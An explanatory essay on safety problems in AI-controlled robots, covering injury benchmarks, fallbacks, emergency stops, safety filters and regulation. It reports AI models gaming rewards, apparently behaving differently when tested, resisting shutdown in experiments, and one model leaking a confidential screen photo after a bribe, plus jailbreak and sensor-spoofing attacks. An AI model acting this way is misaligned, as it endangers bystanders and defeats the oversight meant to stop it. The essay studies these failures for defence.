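A robot can heat a pan, cook the food and serve it, with each step safe in itself, and still create a fire hazard by leaving the burner on. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) uses a similar cooking task to argue that a safety check has to cover the state of the room when the robot finishes, as well as each action.

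Ma and colleagues describe a related problem between a robot's programs. A language model sets a goal, a planner computes a path to it, and a controller follows the path. Each has its own measure of success, and each passes on only part of its information. If the owner says "careful, it's full", the planner may receive only the goal of moving a mug to the table. The controller then receives a list of positions and times. It can follow that list perfectly and still spill hot coffee on someone, because the language model didn't pass on the warning.

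Factory robots also have several layers of software, but one team can examine the whole sequence before production starts, and the sequence then stays the same. All four problems predate learned policies. Factories kept them manageable by fixing the task, the objects and the surroundings, but a household robot has to work when none of these is fixed.

### Physical norms that nobody has written down

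Chest compressions on a person whose heart has stopped have to be hard enough that ribs sometimes break. This is justified because the patient would otherwise die, but the same push on a healthy person would be assault. A force sensor would give the same reading in both cases, so no limit on force can allow the compressions and forbid the assault.

A pulse sensor might settle that case, but others depend on facts that no sensor can measure. A physiotherapist may bend a stiff knee until it hurts because the patient has agreed to it. A care robot doing the same would need to know that the patient had agreed, perhaps from a record where patients state what they consent to. It would also need to notice if the patient changed their mind.

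People follow many physical rules that they would struggle to list, such as offering a knife handle first or not carrying a kettle over a sleeping baby. Barez points out in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) that a self-driving car at least has traffic law to follow, while a kitchen or a hospital room has no equivalent. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded the robot-safety laboratory Convergent Robotics, add that a car stays safe largely by not touching anything. A robot that washes dishes or helps someone out of bed has to touch things all day, so its rules must distinguish good contact from bad.

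*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) creates test questions by taking a yes-or-no question about safety and asking a language model to add one fact that reverses the answer. For example, putting a cup of tea on a low table is fine unless a toddler is playing beside it. If one added fact can so often reverse the answer, a list of rules will always need another exception.

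But people learn these norms without a complete list, and a model trained on enormous amounts of human writing may learn many of them too. Researchers can test how many it has learned.

### Testing with hospital records

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built a test called ASIMOV-2.0 partly from American injury records. About 100 hospital emergency departments contribute to these records, which cover some 500,000 injuries a year. One begins with a three-year-old who has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, used AI models to turn such reports into scenarios, and people supplied the correct answers. The test has three parts:

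- 319 written scenarios, with questions about the likely injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action.
- 287 generated videos, each 5 to 10 seconds long, in which a safe situation becomes dangerous. The model has to say when someone could last have prevented the injury.
- 164 generated images, each paired with a limit on what the robot can do, such as a maximum load. The model has to point to objects it can handle within that limit.

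In September 2025, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified the likely injury in the written scenarios 92.3 per cent of the time on average. The top score for predicting whether an action would make things safer was only 74 per cent. Some models did even worse on video, where GPT-5's accuracy was 40 per cent lower than on text. On the images, even the best model broke the stated limit in 38.6 per cent of cases. The models could usually identify how people get hurt, but they often failed to apply this to images and video.

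Scores have risen quickly since then. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, present Google's newer planning model for robots, released in July. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, lists the figures from Google's safety chart:

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects people within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
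| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) | 97.9% | 93.0% |

IT Brief UK reports that Google's safety claim for the new model is based on ASIMOV-2.0, so the first column is probably comparable with the 2025 results on images. Two of these models weren't built for robots, which suggests that general progress in AI accounts for much of the improvement. These numbers are evidence that models can learn unwritten physical norms.

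These high scores have important limits. ASIMOV-2.0 uses generated pictures and no real robots. Jindal and colleagues also removed scenarios on which their human raters disagreed, which makes the answers more reliable but excludes the cases in which the norm is unclear. And missing a person 7 per cent of the time would be far too often for a device meant to keep a machine from hitting people. Google DeepMind acknowledges this in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which says the feature that stops a robot near people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and in *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work.

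In July the company also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). These behaviors are a better test of a robot than whether it can name the injury in a story.

### From recognising danger to acting on it

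*SafeAgentBench* (2024) tested agents' actions directly, though only in a simulated home. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, it has 750 tasks, such as putting bread on a stove and turning the stove on, which cover ten kinds of hazard. The most cautious of eight agents refused only 10 per cent of the openly hazardous tasks. A better language model improved the agents' planning but hardly changed how often they noticed danger.

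Those models are two years old. Knowledge has improved since then, but the gap between knowledge and action remains. In the 2026 trials by Sun and colleagues, which used real robot arms, newer models still refused unsafe requests much less often when they controlled the robot than when they answered in text.

Most such tests count refusals or correct answers, which are poor measures of how badly somebody would be hurt. *From bits to atoms* (2026) proposes grading outcomes by severity. Its highest grade covers death, severe injury and comparable irreversible harm, whether or not a separate safety mechanism also failed. A robot that drops one sock in fifty and a robot that spills one kettle in fifty have the same failure rate, so a buyer would need severity grades to see which one to avoid.

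### A robot photographs a confidential screen

*Butter-Bench* mainly tested whether language models could run errands in an office, such as finding a package of butter and delivering it. The robot, a TurtleBot 4, has wheels, a camera and a tray but no arms, so the test measured planning rather than dexterity. Each model tried each of six tasks five times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent, while three people who steered the same robot remotely averaged 95 per cent. No model ever noticed that the person it was looking for had left their desk.

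Sharrock and colleagues then tried to get the models to misbehave. They made it appear that a model's battery was low and its charger was broken, and offered to fix the charger if the model sent them a picture of a laptop at an empty desk. The screen showed a document, clearly marked confidential, about staff who would lose their jobs. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture. GPT-5 declined to share what was on the screen, but told the user where the laptop was when he offered to come and close it.

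This experiment doesn't establish that a model will photograph secrets it would refuse to reveal in text. Claude described the screen as an email inbox, and Sharrock and colleagues say it may not have understood that the document was confidential. They also didn't give the same model a matching request in text. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, by the Physical AI Safety Institute, a non-profit founded in 2026, nevertheless makes that claim and treats the experiment as evidence that a chatbot's restrictions are shallow. The comparison by Sun and colleagues, which included a matching text request, supports the institute's conclusion much better.

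The photograph does show a risk that a body adds. A robot with a camera can see any screen, letter or whiteboard it passes, whereas an email assistant can leak only what its account can open. Even if the laptop and the robot had both had perfect security, the document would still have got out because somebody left the screen on.

### Reward gaming through a body

Many robots also learn by reinforcement learning. The policy tries movements, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. Reward gaming happens when the policy learns to score well without doing the task.

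The classic example comes from work on training simulated robots without writing a formula for each task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips and asked which looked better. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hold its hand in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The evaluators couldn't judge depth on a flat screen, so they rewarded this behavior. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see.

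Today a vision-language model often judges whether a robot has succeeded, because it is cheaper than a person. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy to assemble a nut with such a model as the only judge. The model often classified the task as successful too early. The policy's reward kept rising during training, but it never completed the task.

A judge can be fairly accurate and still cause this. According to Utomo, Gemini Robotics ER 2 correctly tells success from failure in 82.4 per cent of videos. If its mistakes were random, they would only slow training. But training rewards whatever the judge accepts, so the policy drifts towards movements that the judge wrongly accepts. The *CriticHack* (2026) benchmark tests visual rewards for this problem while a robot policy is being optimised against them.

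Good public examples from physical robots are scarce. *RoboReward* (2026) used an AI judge to train a real robot, which learned better than with a Gemini judge from 2025 but not as well as with rewards from people. Although this is a success rather than a case of gaming, the conditions for gaming now exist on real hardware. No judge tested in the paper was good at all kinds of task.

Coding agents game rewards too, for instance by changing a test so that faulty code passes. Programmers can often respond with a stricter test that checks the exact output. But the system that scores a robot has to infer from images whether a screw is tight or a gas tap is fully closed, and the robot's hand can block the camera even if no one planned it.

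### The gap between simulation and reality

Developers would like to find all these failures before a robot enters a home, but some tests are too dangerous to run and others take too long. Nobody may put a real child next to a hot pan to see what the robot does. If a robot completes n tasks without an accident, its developers can be 95 per cent confident only that the accident rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 tasks without an accident. At two minutes each, those tasks take one robot about six weeks of continuous work, and developers may have to start again with each new version of the policy.

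A simulator can run 30,000 tasks overnight. Developers can use the results to judge the real robot's safety only if dangerous failures are as common in the simulator as in the world, and the reality gap makes that doubtful. Simulators are improving, and some can accurately predict which of several policies will perform best on a real robot. That helps developers choose a policy, but it doesn't tell them how often that policy will hurt somebody.

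Test results can err in either direction. In Utomo's figures, Gemini Robotics ER 2 scored 42.9 per cent when it directed a simulated robot, 60.0 per cent with a real one and 74.0 per cent when a person operated the robot on the model's instructions. The model scored lower in simulation than on the real robot, perhaps because the tasks differed. The higher score with a human operator suggests that people correct vague instructions without saying so, so a demonstration with a person at the controls can make a planner look safer than it is.

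Alt and colleagues also worry that a robot model might behave more carefully in a simulator than in a home, because language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and a simulated kitchen looks different from a real one. This is still a prediction for robots, but if it is correct, it would make simulator tests less reliable even if the simulated physics were perfect.

### Fleets that share one model

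Robots that run the same model make the same mistakes, unlike bad drivers, whose mistakes vary. One version of Gemini Robotics 2 controls three different robot bodies, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a smaller model that also works with several types of robot. Parada says the smaller model can usually adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples. A flaw in such a model could appear in products from several manufacturers at once.

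Sharing a model doesn't by itself increase the average number of accidents. Suppose 10,000 robots each have a one in 10,000 chance of causing an accident on any given day. The average is one accident a day, whether or not the robots share a model. If the accidents are independent, a day with ten or more will almost never happen. But if they all have the same cause, such as new packaging that reaches every shop on the same morning, there may be no accidents for 27 years and then 10,000 in a day. Hospitals could cope with one accident a day but not with 10,000 at once, and years without an accident would be poor evidence that the robots were safe.

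Ordinary software has this problem too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved. One correction can also improve every robot that shares a model, as has happened with recalls of robotaxi software. But correcting the model does not undo what the robots have already done to their surroundings. Alt and colleagues note that shutting down or changing a fleet may require people to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes, and stopping thousands of robots mid-task can itself be dangerous.

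### Which problems hardware adds

We can sort these problems by whether software agents, such as those that write code or handle email, also have them, and by whether the usual remedies work as well on a robot.

| Group | Problems | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The same in purely digital agents | Incomplete requests; permitted steps that add up to harm | Digital agents have these problems, and checking the whole plan helps in both cases |
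| Worse with hardware | Effects that depend on the state; growing errors; unwritten norms; reward gaming; testing before release; shared-model failures | Digital agents have these problems too, but exact records, copies and backups make them easier to manage |
| Found only with hardware | Slipping, spilling and crushing; momentum; wear | Software has no mass and doesn't wear out |

Wear belongs in the last row because it changes the robot's hardware but not its software. If the pads on a gripper wear smooth, friction falls, and the robot starts to drop glasses that it handled safely last year under the same policy.

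Engineers have calculated forces, stopping distances and maintenance intervals for generations, so the problems that only hardware has are the ones they understand best. The most difficult problems, in the middle row, are alignment problems that nobody has fully solved for chatbots. The tools that make these problems tolerable in chatbots work less well when the AI has a body.

### Irreversible actions by digital agents

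A sceptic can object that the middle row exaggerates the difference. A digital agent can delete a company's only copy of its records, send money to a fraudster or publish a patient's diagnosis, all of which are hard or impossible to undo. Digital mistakes can also spread much further, because one agent may have access to thousands of computers, whereas a robot can hurt only the people within its reach.

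This is correct but incomplete. Irreversibility alone doesn't make robots a special case, and much depends on what safeguards engineers can add before the irreversible step. A bank can hold a large payment for a day, and a company can keep deleted files for a month. These measures work because digital actions can be delayed. Robots can use some of the same measures. A kitchen robot, for example, could safely wait for its owner's permission before lighting the stove. But when a pan starts to slip, the robot has only half a second to react, which is too little time to ask.

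The sceptic's argument therefore holds for the many decisions that a robot can postpone, but not for movements already under way.

### The case for a separate field

The Physical AI Safety Institute concludes that robots need their own safety research. It says companies have raised more than $18.7 billion to build general-purpose robot models and humanoids, but it knows of almost no dedicated funding for making those models safe. It also argues that a capable robot could carry out a harmful plan by itself, while a chatbot would have to persuade a person to do it. The institute concedes that, for now, persuading a person would be much easier than controlling a robot well enough to carry out the plan.

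Vijay Kumar of the University of Pennsylvania, quoted by Scheffler, shares the concern about existing safeguards, which he says developers designed "for pixels, not physics". The institute adds that robot models differ from chatbots in structure and often run on the robot itself to avoid delays. A company can watch and restrict a model on its own servers much more easily than one inside a machine that somebody else owns.

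The institute is asking for donations, so it has a reason to describe the field as empty. Google's work on ASIMOV shows that at least one large developer spends money on the problem, although outsiders can't easily check a company's tests of its own product. The claim that physical robots need separate research is more convincing for problems that hardware makes worse than for incomplete requests, where research on chatbots should also apply to robots.

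The institute does not worry much about ordinary failures. Robot models typically succeed in 80 to 90 per cent of laboratory trials, and it expects companies to fix the remaining failures because nobody would buy a robot that fails so often. That is probably right for minor failures such as broken plates. But a household that sees its robot work perfectly for a year will stop watching it and stand closer while it uses the stove, so a rare failure is more likely to hurt someone.

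## Stopping a moving machine and limiting what the policy can do

A laptop can be switched off by holding down its power button, and the worst result is usually some lost work. A drone that loses power 20 metres above the ground hits it at about 70 km/h. A walking robot that loses power falls over, perhaps onto the person who switched it off. A car that loses power in fast traffic leaves its passengers in the path of the vehicles behind.

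Each of these machines has to do something to reach a safe state, such as land, plant both feet or pull over. Its designers therefore have to choose a fallback, the action it takes when something goes wrong.

### Stop categories

Engineers sort stops into three categories by what happens to the power. The table follows the definitions in Universal Robots' *Glossary* for robot arm users and in a summary by the equipment maker Schneider Electric. The last column applies each category to the kitchen arm.

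| Category | What the machine does | An arm carrying a pan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once and stops however it can | Every joint brakes as hard as possible, and the arm may leave its planned path |
| 1 | Stops under control, then loses power | The arm slows down along its path, then mechanical brakes hold it |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps its power | The arm slows down along its path, and its motors hold it |

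A category 0 stop is the most dependable because it needs no working software. In a typical design, the emergency-stop button opens two contactors (heavy electrical switches), either of which can cut the power on its own. Cutting the power is nearly always safe for an arm bolted to a factory floor, though the arm may spill what it is carrying.

Cutting the power to a walking robot is dangerous. Machinery standards treat a machine without power as harmless, but a humanoid without power falls. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "fail-passive gap". In a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop, the pair of contactors has an estimated 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. A humanoid has no equivalent part to rate. It uses the same balancing software to stop as it does to walk, and nobody has established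 how often that software fails.

To find out how much of a humanoid's stopping process engineers could certify, the team built a work cell for a Unitree G1 EDU that carried small cubes along a conveyor. A row of light beams, called a light curtain, guarded the open side. When someone broke a beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a radio message to a program on the robot, which commanded the balancing software to bring the robot to a standstill. Established methods can rate the light curtain and the safety controller, but not yet what happens inside the robot.

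The researchers also cut the radio link in four different ways, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot stopped within 1.3 seconds and stayed on its feet. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are compatible with a failure rate of one in five. Ding and colleagues expect mid-step stops to be the hardest, because a robot on one leg has to put its other foot down before it can stand still. Stopping too abruptly could also knock the robot over.

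They tentatively compare the humanoid's stop to category 1. Category 2 seems closer, since the robot needs power to stay upright after it has stopped, but the international standard ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, also found that most robot standards assume the machine is fixed in place or stable when still. BSI, the British standards body, has published a proposal for a safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots, and ISO has prepared a committee draft.

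### How far away people need to be

Even a perfect stop takes time, and a person can walk a long way in that time. Engineers have traditionally calculated how far a light curtain must be from the danger with this formula:

S = KT + C

S is the separation distance and K is the speed at which a person approaches. T is the time from when the sensor detects the person until the dangerous movement ends. C allows for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor reacts.

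The current edition of the standard, ISO 13855:2024, splits the allowance into two parts. The safety company Pilz gives the new formula in *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*:

S = (K × T) + D + Z

D (written D_DS in the standard) is the reaching distance. Z covers uncertainties such as measurement errors and brakes that weaken with age. The standard sets K at 1.6 m/s for a walking person. If a machine takes half a second to stop, the person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres, so the light curtain must be at least that far from the danger, plus any allowance.

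The humanoid needs more space. Ding and colleagues measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for the robot itself. They put the worst case for the whole system at about 1.1 seconds, during which a person walks 1.76 metres. That figure seems to assume the typical radio delay. The system allows a delay of up to 192 milliseconds before the robot stops automatically, which would raise the worst case to nearly 1.3 seconds and the distance to about 2 metres. The workspace measured 3 metres by 1.5 metres.

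The formula also assumes that the danger stays in one place. Pilz explains that the 2024 edition adds a term for how far a mobile machine can travel before it stops. For a robot that kept walking towards someone at 0.5 m/s for 1.1 seconds, this term would add 0.55 metres.

An intruder could make a correctly calculated distance too short by delaying the stop message, without forging any messages. A half-second delay adds half a second to T, and a person walks another 0.8 metres in that time. The time limit on the radio link protects against this, because the robot stops if no valid message arrives in time.

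The standard mostly doesn't apply to homes. ISO (2024) covers only the protection of people aged 14 and over, and excludes running, jumping, falling, heat and ejected liquids. It therefore doesn't cover a toddler who runs into the kitchen while a robot is holding hot oil, and a robot maker would have to find its own values for K and the allowances.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi braked too late, hit the woman at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and ran over her with a front wheel. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath, and started driving again one-twentieth of a second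 later.

The car was carrying out its fallback, which was to pull over after certain collisions and reach a "minimal risk condition", the car industry's term for a stable, stopped state. It had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and pulling over makes sense after a minor bump from the side. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with injuries, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

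The car might have gone on for 100 feet. It stopped earlier because her body was holding it back and one wheel began to spin, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement. The software never detected that someone was underneath, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

Nobody had attacked the car, and the investigators found no hardware or software failure in the usual sense, so even perfect device security would not have changed the outcome. Because the fallback depended on the same perception that had just failed, the car performed a manoeuvre suited to an accident that hadn't happened.

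Koopman argues that once the car had probably hit a pedestrian, it should have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff to move again. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. The investigators acknowledged that an alert human driver would have stayed put and got out to look.

### Robotaxis waiting for advice

Two years later, Waymo's robotaxis in the same city had the opposite problem. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. These staff advise a car but don't take control of it, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains.

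One car that waits a few seconds for advice rarely bothers anyone, but during the power cut so many cars requested it at once that the staff couldn't keep up. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but admits that the backlog of requests added to congestion. Fortune (2025) described videos of cars stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

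The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Fortune put Waymo's fleet in the city at "hundreds", so this total may include some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer.

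No intruder was involved here either. The cars had stopped, which is considered safe for one car on a quiet street, but a street full of stopped cars can keep an ambulance from reaching a patient. Waymo had designed the confirmation requests when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

Waymo has since changed the fallback. A company director says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that Waymo can now tell the whole fleet about a power cut, so the cars no longer need to ask remote staff at dark lights. This should reduce the backlog, but the company declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has per car. Going ahead without asking also has risks, because police often direct traffic when the lights fail. Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 partly because they had trouble with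 intersections that people were controlling by hand, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The recall may be unrelated to the earlier change, but it shows how hard it is to decide when a car should go ahead without asking.

Koopman's remedy for the Cruise crash is to have the car ask a person before moving, but such requests overwhelmed Waymo's staff. A company could reserve human approval for rare events, such as a likely injury, and let cars handle common ones themselves. Even then, a fallback that works for one machine needs a separate test of what happens when a thousand machines use it at once. The machines also need enough reserve energy to carry it out. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026.

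Attackers could exploit a poor fallback. Someone who knew that cars stop when they lose contact or can't interpret a signal could block a street without taking over any of them. Device security can prevent a forged stop command, but it can't prevent radio jamming or a real power cut.

### A stop button that anyone can press

Anyone should be able to trigger a robot's emergency stop, including people who are locked out of its other controls, because the person nearest to a dangerous robot may be a visitor, a child or a cleaner who has no account. Kollmorgen, which makes motors and drives, says that a single person's manual action must trigger an emergency stop. NIST therefore rejects passwords on stop buttons. The Vision 60 robot made the mistake of leaving its movement controls as open as its stop command.

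The conflict is easier to resolve if engineers separate three functions that a phone app might put on one screen:

- Stopping a machine that someone can see. A physical button on or beside the robot needs no password, because reaching it already requires being there. A prankster can stop only one machine.
- Stopping machines from a distance. An open network command would let a stranger halt a whole fleet, possibly in traffic, so this function needs authentication. A local button must remain available if the login fails.
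- Starting again. In the Siemens work cell, the robot stays still until an operator has cleared the area and confirmed this on a control screen. A login is acceptable here, since a delay leaves the robot in its safe state.

A wireless stop button is useless if its message doesn't arrive, so engineers often have the controller continually send messages that allow the robot to move, and the robot stops when they cease. The G1 stopped this way in the 12 link-loss trials. This design protects people if the radio fails, but it also lets anyone with a jammer stop the robot. That may be an acceptable nuisance in a factory cell, but a drone over a crowd or a car on a railway crossing needs a safer response to a lost link than stopping.

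The work cell's radio link also shows that a link can meet a demanding safety standard and still need cryptographic protection. Its safety protocol, PROFIsafe, numbers each message, sets a time limit and adds a checksum, a short number used to detect changed bits. These measures catch accidental errors very reliably, but an attacker who knows the format can compute a valid checksum for a false message. To forge an authentication code, the attacker would also need the secret key.

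In some experiments, AI models, including some that controlled robots, have resisted shutdown. This is another reason a stop should not depend on the learned policy.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

An emergency stop is a last resort, and a person may press it too late. A safety filter can intervene earlier. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed an influential kind of filter, the Simplex design. It pairs a capable controller that engineers can't fully verify with a simple one that they can:

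1. The capable controller, which could be a learned policy, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the machine's state after that command.
3. If the simple controller could still bring the machine to a safe state from there, the monitor lets the command through.
4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over, and it keeps control until the machine is well within its limits again.

Suppose a delivery robot drives at 2 m/s and its simple controller can brake at 2 m/s². It needs v²/2b = 1 metre to stop, where v is its speed and b its braking deceleration. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks. The simple controller therefore has to take over while the robot is at least 1.2 metres from an obstacle. With a threshold of 1 metre, the robot might already be too close to stop when the monitor next checks.

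The advantage is that engineers have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller. The policy can be as complicated as its makers like, and they can replace it without repeating the proof. The verified geofence on the HACMS aircraft worked in a similar way, since it didn't depend on why another program was steering out of the permitted area.

A simple formula gives the braking distance of a wheeled robot, but no such formula exists for a humanoid with 29 joints. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict whether a G1 humanoid could stop safely from a given state. For training data, they took states from the robot's normal work, triggered a fixed fallback from each one in a simulator, and recorded whether the robot reached a stable stance without falling or hitting anything. With these predictions,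 the robot could start its fallback while a safe stop was still possible.

In these tests, most failed stops occurred while the robot's legs were still. The fallback moves the robot's arms to a standard position without accounting for what is around them, so a robot reaching over the conveyor could hit the conveyor. Pressing the emergency stop on a kitchen robot with the same fallback might make it swing a hot pan.

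The monitor can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a state from which the robot can't stop safely, or raise a false alarm in a state from which it can. Its designers can trade one kind for the other:

| Test | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, cautious setting | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Simulation, balanced setting | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Five runs recorded on a real G1 | 94.1% | 70.0% |

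Sun, Pan and colleagues overstate their result when they argue that recognising more than 99 per cent of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, the second of four levels that functional safety uses to grade protection. The figure comes from a simulator, at a setting that would interrupt the robot in more than a third of safe states, and their monitor did worse on data from the real robot. In another simulated test, the monitor recognised 75 per cent of unsafe states, down from 89, when the floor had more grip than usual, because the robot's feet caught and it tipped over. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, write more cautiously that a monitor trained on data can reduce the risk but doesn't by itself provide the evidence needed for certification.

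A learned monitor also makes the Simplex design less attractive, because engineers have to trust a second neural network to decide when to switch from the policy to the simpler fallback.

### Slowing down near a limit

Handing over control is abrupt. A control barrier function instead adjusts the policy's commands a little at a time. Engineers first choose a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The filter then keeps h(x) ≥ 0 by allowing only commands that satisfy

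dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which the safety margin changes, and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. A machine that starts with a margin of h(0) and always obeys the condition has a margin of at least h(0)e^(−αt) after t seconds, which never falls below zero.

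Suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a person. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.5 metres. If the person stands still and the robot approaches at speed v, the distance shrinks at v, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second, a robot 2 metres away has a margin h of 1.5 metres and may approach at up to 1.5 m/s. At 1 metre the limit is 0.5 m/s, and at half a metre it is zero.

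At a distance of 2 metres, the filter leaves a command of 1.2 m/s unchanged but reduces a command of 2 m/s to 1.5 m/s. With several joints or directions, the filter solves a small optimisation problem many times a second to find the permitted command closest to the policy's original one.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail:

- The machine can carry out the filter's command. In the example, the robot has to brake at up to 1.5 m/s². If the engineers chose α = 3, it could approach at 4.5 m/s but would have to brake at 13.5 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can manage.
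- The model includes everything that moves. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.1 m/s even when they are 2 metres apart. A robot with its back to a wall can't do that.
- The measurements are correct.

The last assumption matters most for security. Suppose the robot measures 2 metres when the person is 1 metre away. The filter then allows 1.5 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. If the sensor keeps overestimating by 1 metre, the robot reaches the person in about 1.1 seconds, still moving at 0.5 m/s, even though the filter's arithmetic is correct at every step.

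Engineers can allow for ordinary sensor errors if they know how large those errors can be. If a sensor is never off by more than 0.3 metres, they can subtract 0.3 from every reading, which reduces the speed limit at 2 metres from 1.5 to 1.2 m/s. An attacker can cause larger errors. The lidar attack by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues hid a pedestrian completely, and if a person is missing from the filter's input, there is no distance to put in the formula. An attacker would find it harder to falsify the input of a filter that has its own sensor, of a different type from the policy's.

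The filter treats the person and the robot as two points some distance apart, but a robot holding a hot pan can burn someone beyond its gripper's reach. Engineers can add a margin for the pan if the robot recognises it, but they can't define an h(x) for the many physical norms that nobody has written down. The formula therefore works best for limits that are easy to measure, such as distance, speed and force.

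### Filters for robots that take instructions

RoboGuard extends this approach to language-model planners. When a plan breaks one of RoboGuard's formal safety rules, the system changes it to obey the rules while staying as close as possible to what the user wanted. A control barrier function changes a speed command in much the same way.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, the paper that introduced RoboGuard, reports that under worst-case jailbreaks it cut the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out from over 92 per cent to below 3 per cent. This held in simulation and on real robots, and the robots did not get worse at safe tasks. In the later comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues, RoboGuard only halved the harm. The two tests used different tasks and attacks, so neither result predicts how well RoboGuard would work in a new home. The second is probably a better guide to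 unfamiliar situations, because RoboGuard's designers had no part in choosing its tasks or attacks.

Such filters can miss a hazard that develops after the check. *RoboSafe* argues that fixed rules miss risks that depend on timing or on changes in the scene. Its alternative judges each action as it comes, but it blocked most safe instructions in the same comparison, which could tempt an owner to switch it off.

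A robot can use several filters together. A RoboGuard-style check could reject a plan to pour bleach into a saucepan of acid, a danger that a barrier function based on distance would not detect. The barrier function could keep the arm away from a bystander during an acceptable plan. A fixed cap on joint speed would limit the damage if both failed. Together, these layers protect against more than any one of them would alone, but they aren't fully independent if they all rely on the same camera.

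### What standards and law require

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition is the first to include cybersecurity requirements, but they apply only where a security flaw could affect the robot's safety. They would cover an altered speed limit, for example, but not a stolen production plan. The standard was originally developed for robots that repeat programmed movements, and it offers no accepted method for certifying a learned policy.

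The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It goes further and, unlike ISO 10218, is binding on anyone who sells such machines in the EU. On security, it requires that:

- connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard;
- manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against both accidental and deliberate corruption;
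- the machine must keep evidence of any intervention in that software;
- control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

The regulation also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. It is less clear whether these requirements cover a policy that its maker trained once and then left unchanged.

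A filter can enforce a movement boundary, but this offers limited protection, since an arm could swing a hot pan at someone beside the stove without leaving its permitted space. Limiting the robot to a "defined task" is stricter, but someone has to define a household robot's task, and a definition such as "help in the kitchen" rules out very little.

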